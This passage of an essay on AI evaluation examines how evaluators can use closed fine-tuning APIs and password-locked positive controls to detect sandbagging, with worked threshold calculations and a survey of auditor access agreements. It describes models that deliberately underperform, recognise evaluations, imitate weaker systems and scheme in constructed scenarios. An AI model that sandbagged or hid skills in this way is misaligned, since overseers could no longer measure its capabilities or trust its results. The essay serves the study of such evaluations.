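Whether the method works depends on how the model holds back. Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about supervised training, since a rule such as "do badly when tested" is simple and a few examples should remove it. But a model might recognise its own writing. It could then imitate the demonstrator's words during training and still underperform when it continues its own words in the test. The essay suggests demonstrations that switch irregularly between the model's writing and a human's. An evaluator could build these for a closed API because they consist only of text.

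The tuned model may not match the one at issue if it is older, or if the real system has better tools. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model gains from tools, software that lets it act as an agent, or very large training runs that teach new skills.

How much a negative finding shows depends on the threat being assessed. Redwood Research argues that when the concern is human attackers, evaluators stand in for them, so the result is only as good as the evaluators' skill and resources compared with the attackers'. If the attackers are ordinary customers of the same API, the hidden settings limit them too, so a well-resourced evaluator's failure is good evidence that they would also fail. It is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with stolen weights, or what a sandbagging model, which might later stop sandbagging,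 could do.

### A threshold calculation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a closed model scores 30% on a test of a dangerous skill. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can reach 60%. The evaluator fine-tunes the model through the API, and its score rises to 52%.

The evaluator wants to know what the model would score with nothing suppressed. Rearranging the definition of the recovery fraction gives:

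estimated score = score before training + (gain from training ÷ recovery fraction)

| Assumed recovery fraction | Estimated score | Compared with the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 52.0% | Below |
| 0.8 | 57.5% | Below |
| 0.73 | About 60% | Level |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | Above |
| 0.5 | 74.0% | Above |

The break-even recovery fraction is the observed gain divided by the gain needed to reach the threshold, or 22 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.73. If the training recovers more than that fraction of a suppressed skill, the model is below the threshold. The API doesn't show what fraction the training recovers, and published experiments don't settle it, because their results range from near 0 to more than 1.

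The formula treats the whole gain as recovery, which can make the estimate too high. Suppose 8 of the 22 points came from learning the answer format. The starting score should then be 38% and the recovered gain 14 points, so with a recovery fraction of 0.6 the estimate is 61.3% instead of 66.7%.

Dividing by the recovery fraction also magnifies chance errors in the scores. With 100 test questions and a recovery fraction of exactly 0.8, the estimate of 57.5% has a standard error of about six points, if the errors in the two scores are independent. One participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* considers strict guarantees unachievable and suggests acting when the 95% upper bound of the capability estimate crosses the threshold. The model fails by that rule, because its one-sided upper bound is about 68%. It would still fail with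 1,000 questions, when the bound would be about 61%.

The formula doesn't help if the score doesn't change. A gain of zero divided by any positive recovery fraction is still zero, so the estimate stays at 30%. But the score would also stay the same if the training failed completely, however large the hidden skill. The evaluator instead needs the probability that the training fails completely on a suppressed model.

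Suppose the evaluator initially puts the chance that the model is hiding the skill at 20%, and that training never raises the score of a model that isn't hiding it. If training fails completely on one suppressed model in ten, a flat score lowers the chance of a hidden skill to (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. If training fails on half of them, the chance is 11%. If it fails on nine in ten, the chance is 18%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

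### Positive controls for API training

A positive control is a test of the elicitation method on a model known to hide a skill. It lets the evaluator measure a recovery fraction instead of guessing one. For a closed API, the control could work as follows:

1. The evaluator picks an open-weight model similar to the closed one, and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.
2. They hide the skill in several copies with different kinds of lock, including one that affects only a narrow set of tasks.
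3. A colleague secretly chooses the adapter's rank and layers, the base learning rate and the schedule. The evaluator tries to unlock each copy using only the settings that the API exposes, with the same number of demonstrations, jobs and saved checkpoints as in the real evaluation.
4. The evaluator repeats the attempt with full control, including full fine-tuning.
5. They enter the password to measure the unsuppressed score and calculate both recovery fractions.
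6. They train an unlocked copy in the same way, to see how much the score rises when nothing is hidden.

The colleague should vary the secret settings over several rounds, because outsiders don't know which ones the service uses. Taylor and colleagues set a useful standard for the locks in their contest. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 samples, and the password could not contain help with the task.

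In the next table, which continues the hypothetical, each locked copy scores 30% without the password and 70% with it. The last column applies the API-like recovery fraction to the closed model, whose score rose from 30% to 52%.

| Lock on the open model | Score after API-like training | Score with full control | API-like recovery fraction | Full-control recovery fraction | Estimate for the closed model |
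|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a weaker model | 64% | 68% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 55.9% |
| Narrow lock | 58% | 66% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 61.4% |
| Circuit-broken | 52% | 62% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 70.0% |

Two of the three estimates are above 60%, so the evaluator should not clear the model. They could report that the score reached 52%, that the same procedure recovered 55% to 85% of a known hidden skill on three open models, and that the closed model's real score could therefore be anywhere from 56% to 70%. This is much more informative than reporting only that fine-tuning did not raise the score above the threshold.

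The results with full control show whether better access would help. If the closed model's suppression resembled the circuit-broken lock, the hidden gap would be 40 points. Full control would recover 80% of it and raise the score to 62%, so the evaluator would directly see the model cross the threshold.

An evaluator could also run a rough control on the closed service itself, under its actual hidden settings. One job would train the closed model to answer a harmless kind of problem badly unless the prompt contained a password. A second job would then train the resulting model to answer well without the password. This is probably an easy test, because the same kind of training suppresses the skill and recovers it. If the second job failed, the evaluator would have good reason to distrust every negative result from that service.

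### What carries over to the closed model

The practical lessons from a positive control on open models probably carry over best to the closed model. If the suppressed skill returns in every open model after forty epochs but in none after ten, ten epochs are probably too few for a fair test of the closed model. The control also tests the evaluator's competence, including the quality of their demonstrations and how they choose a checkpoint.

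The exact recovery fraction is less likely to carry over to the closed model, which may be far larger, may have gone through much more reinforcement learning, and may run on a service whose settings resemble none of the colleague's guesses. It is safest to treat the recovery fractions as a range and base the decision on the low end.

Redwood Research lists more basic limits of such tests. The locks are artificial, and a capable model might recognise the stress test and sandbag there too. A test can also measure recovery only up to a level that somebody can already observe, so it can't cover a skill that no one knows how to demonstrate.

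To address the worry about artificial locks, the essay suggests testing several very different kinds of underperformance. If training removes them, as the theory about simple rules predicts, the evaluator has more reason to expect it to work on an unfamiliar kind. This is a reasonable argument against using a single password lock, but it doesn't cover a model that deliberately resists training.

The essay also proposes ruling out sandbagging without training, for example by showing that a model can't come up with sandbagging strategies or that its scores follow the trend of earlier models. According to the essay, models at the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. That argument is harder to make now, because studies cited by Taylor and colleagues describe frontier models that noticed evaluations, imitated weaker systems and schemed in constructed scenarios.

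### Other ways to strengthen the result

Sweeps and repeated runs strengthen a negative finding, but all the jobs share the same hidden adapter rank, layers and schedule. If one of those settings prevents recovery, ten failed jobs could be hardly more informative than two.

Worked examples in the prompt, prefilled answers and expert iteration have different weaknesses from training on demonstrations, so any of them could reveal a skill that this training missed. If they all level off near the same score, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the skill.

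The developer could remove much of the remaining doubt by disclosing the settings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that fine-tuning usually requires carefully configured code and settings, which developers may have spent weeks or months choosing. They recommend sharing these with auditors. For a closed API, a short confidential list of the hidden settings would let the evaluator build a realistic positive control.

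A developer who considers even this list too sensitive could lock a copy of the real model and let the evaluator try to unlock it through the public service. This would measure the recovery fraction on the right model with the right settings, without revealing those settings.

### How much access do auditors need?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has too little access for a rigorous audit. Such black-box testing can't cover the enormous number of possible inputs, and its results depend heavily on which prompts the auditor thinks of. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it, and so can search for dormant skills more directly. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should report what access they had, because readers need this to interpret the results.

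*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: it exposes less of the developer's system, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Testing a fine-tuned model lacks the last advantage, since the public will never use that version. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs more than the minimum. An audit for a suspected hidden skill clearly does, because the model's behaviour in practice may mislead the auditor.

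Closed fine-tuning APIs fall between the usual categories of access. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 as an example of letting outsiders run a training algorithm without seeing the weights, but they consider more customisable APIs necessary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, provided it is *unfiltered*, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box access. A public service that screens the training data and blocks some of the resulting models therefore falls short of grey-box access, and an auditor who reports only "fine-tuning access" may give readers too much confidence.

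The classification could matter for regulation. The EU's AI Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what kind. Charnock and colleagues suggest, as their own interpretation, that black-box access corresponds to what the Code calls best practice, grey-box access to the state of the art, and white-box access to more innovative methods. They expect the standards to change.

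### What a developer can do with full access

Wallace and colleagues' worst-case study of gpt-oss shows how a developer can test a model without the limits of an API. To set an upper bound on misuse, they assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, and trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They reserved the hardest cybersecurity challenges for the final test and used a separate set to decide when to stop training.

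When the cybersecurity training barely raised the score, the researchers checked whether the method was at fault. They tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and two ways of giving the model more tries. None of these added more than four percentage points. They also read the failed attempts and found mostly general problems, such as wasting time, mishandling tools and giving up too early. The model never refused these tasks. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than a single flat score would be.

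Wallace and colleagues had full access, but warn that they may still have under-elicited the model because their training sets were small and incomplete and their tools were simple. Some relevant knowledge may also have been missing from the model because OpenAI had filtered its original training data. A developer with full access can rule out a bad hidden setting, but still needs good demonstrations or tasks that cover the skill.

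The developer benefits from a negative finding, which helps it release the model. This is a reason to give outsiders similar access, or at least to let them check the procedure.

### The access agreements of 2026

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. In principle, such an evaluator could fine-tune a frontier model with the developer's own tools. It isn't clear from the public descriptions of the programmes that followed whether anyone may do so.

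Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the broader of the two. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. If those teams can fine-tune models, METR's staff may be able to as well. They can't see model architecture, so they may not be able to learn exactly which layers an adapter changes. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need approval to publish.

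OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their work concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's task is closest to sandbagging, since Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. These could reveal many of the settings that API users can't see, but the list doesn't mention permission to train a model.

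Critics consider OpenAI's programme much narrower than the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot see internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

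In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement. This was more than ordinary black-box access, but it again came with no stated right to train. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR called for clearer standards on what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

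All of this access is voluntary, so a developer can grant it for one model and withhold it for the next. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5 before release but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

What an evaluator is allowed to publish also affects how readers can interpret a negative finding. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes disputes over information that is both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risk. Training settings could easily be both. If a developer redacts the adapter rank, the learning rate and the number of runs, outsiders can't judge whether the training was strong enough. The evaluator could still publish the recovery fraction from a positive control, which reveals much less.

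### Security and cost

Fuller access carries risks for developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to bypass its safeguards, and that this information or the evaluators' training data could help attackers if leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. Securing and supervising this access takes up the time of staff who may have no experience with such arrangements.

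Much of this risk is manageable because the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that runs arbitrary training code but prevents users from copying the model, though designing one that is both flexible and secure is an open problem. They also suggest supervised work on the developer's premises, and mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. In a third proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the developer runs them on the real one. This suits fine-tuning well, since an evaluator could first refine the code on an open-weight model.

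| Change to an ordinary closed API | Benefit for a negative finding | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses the hidden settings | A realistic positive control and a better choice of learning rates | Reveals part of the company's training method |
| The developer locks a copy of the model for a control | A recovery fraction for the actual model and service | Some staff time and computing |
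| The developer waives data screening | Demonstrations of the skill in question | Creates a model with weaker safeguards |
| The evaluator's own training code runs on the developer's servers | Full fine-tuning and control of every setting | Supervision, computing, and some risk of leaks |

The first two changes seem worthwhile in almost any serious evaluation, because they expose little and address the largest unknown in the threshold calculation. The other two are most useful when the estimate is close to the threshold or the positive control recovers little. If the closed model in the hypothetical had scored 35% after training instead of 52%, even a recovery fraction of 0.25 would put the estimate at only 50%, and full access would be unlikely to change the decision.

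Lack of time may limit evaluators as much as lack of access. The Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week leaves little room for sweeps, repeated runs and a second method. Evaluators can build the locked open-weight models and measure recovery under API-like limits before the developer gives them access, so that they have the whole week for the closed model.
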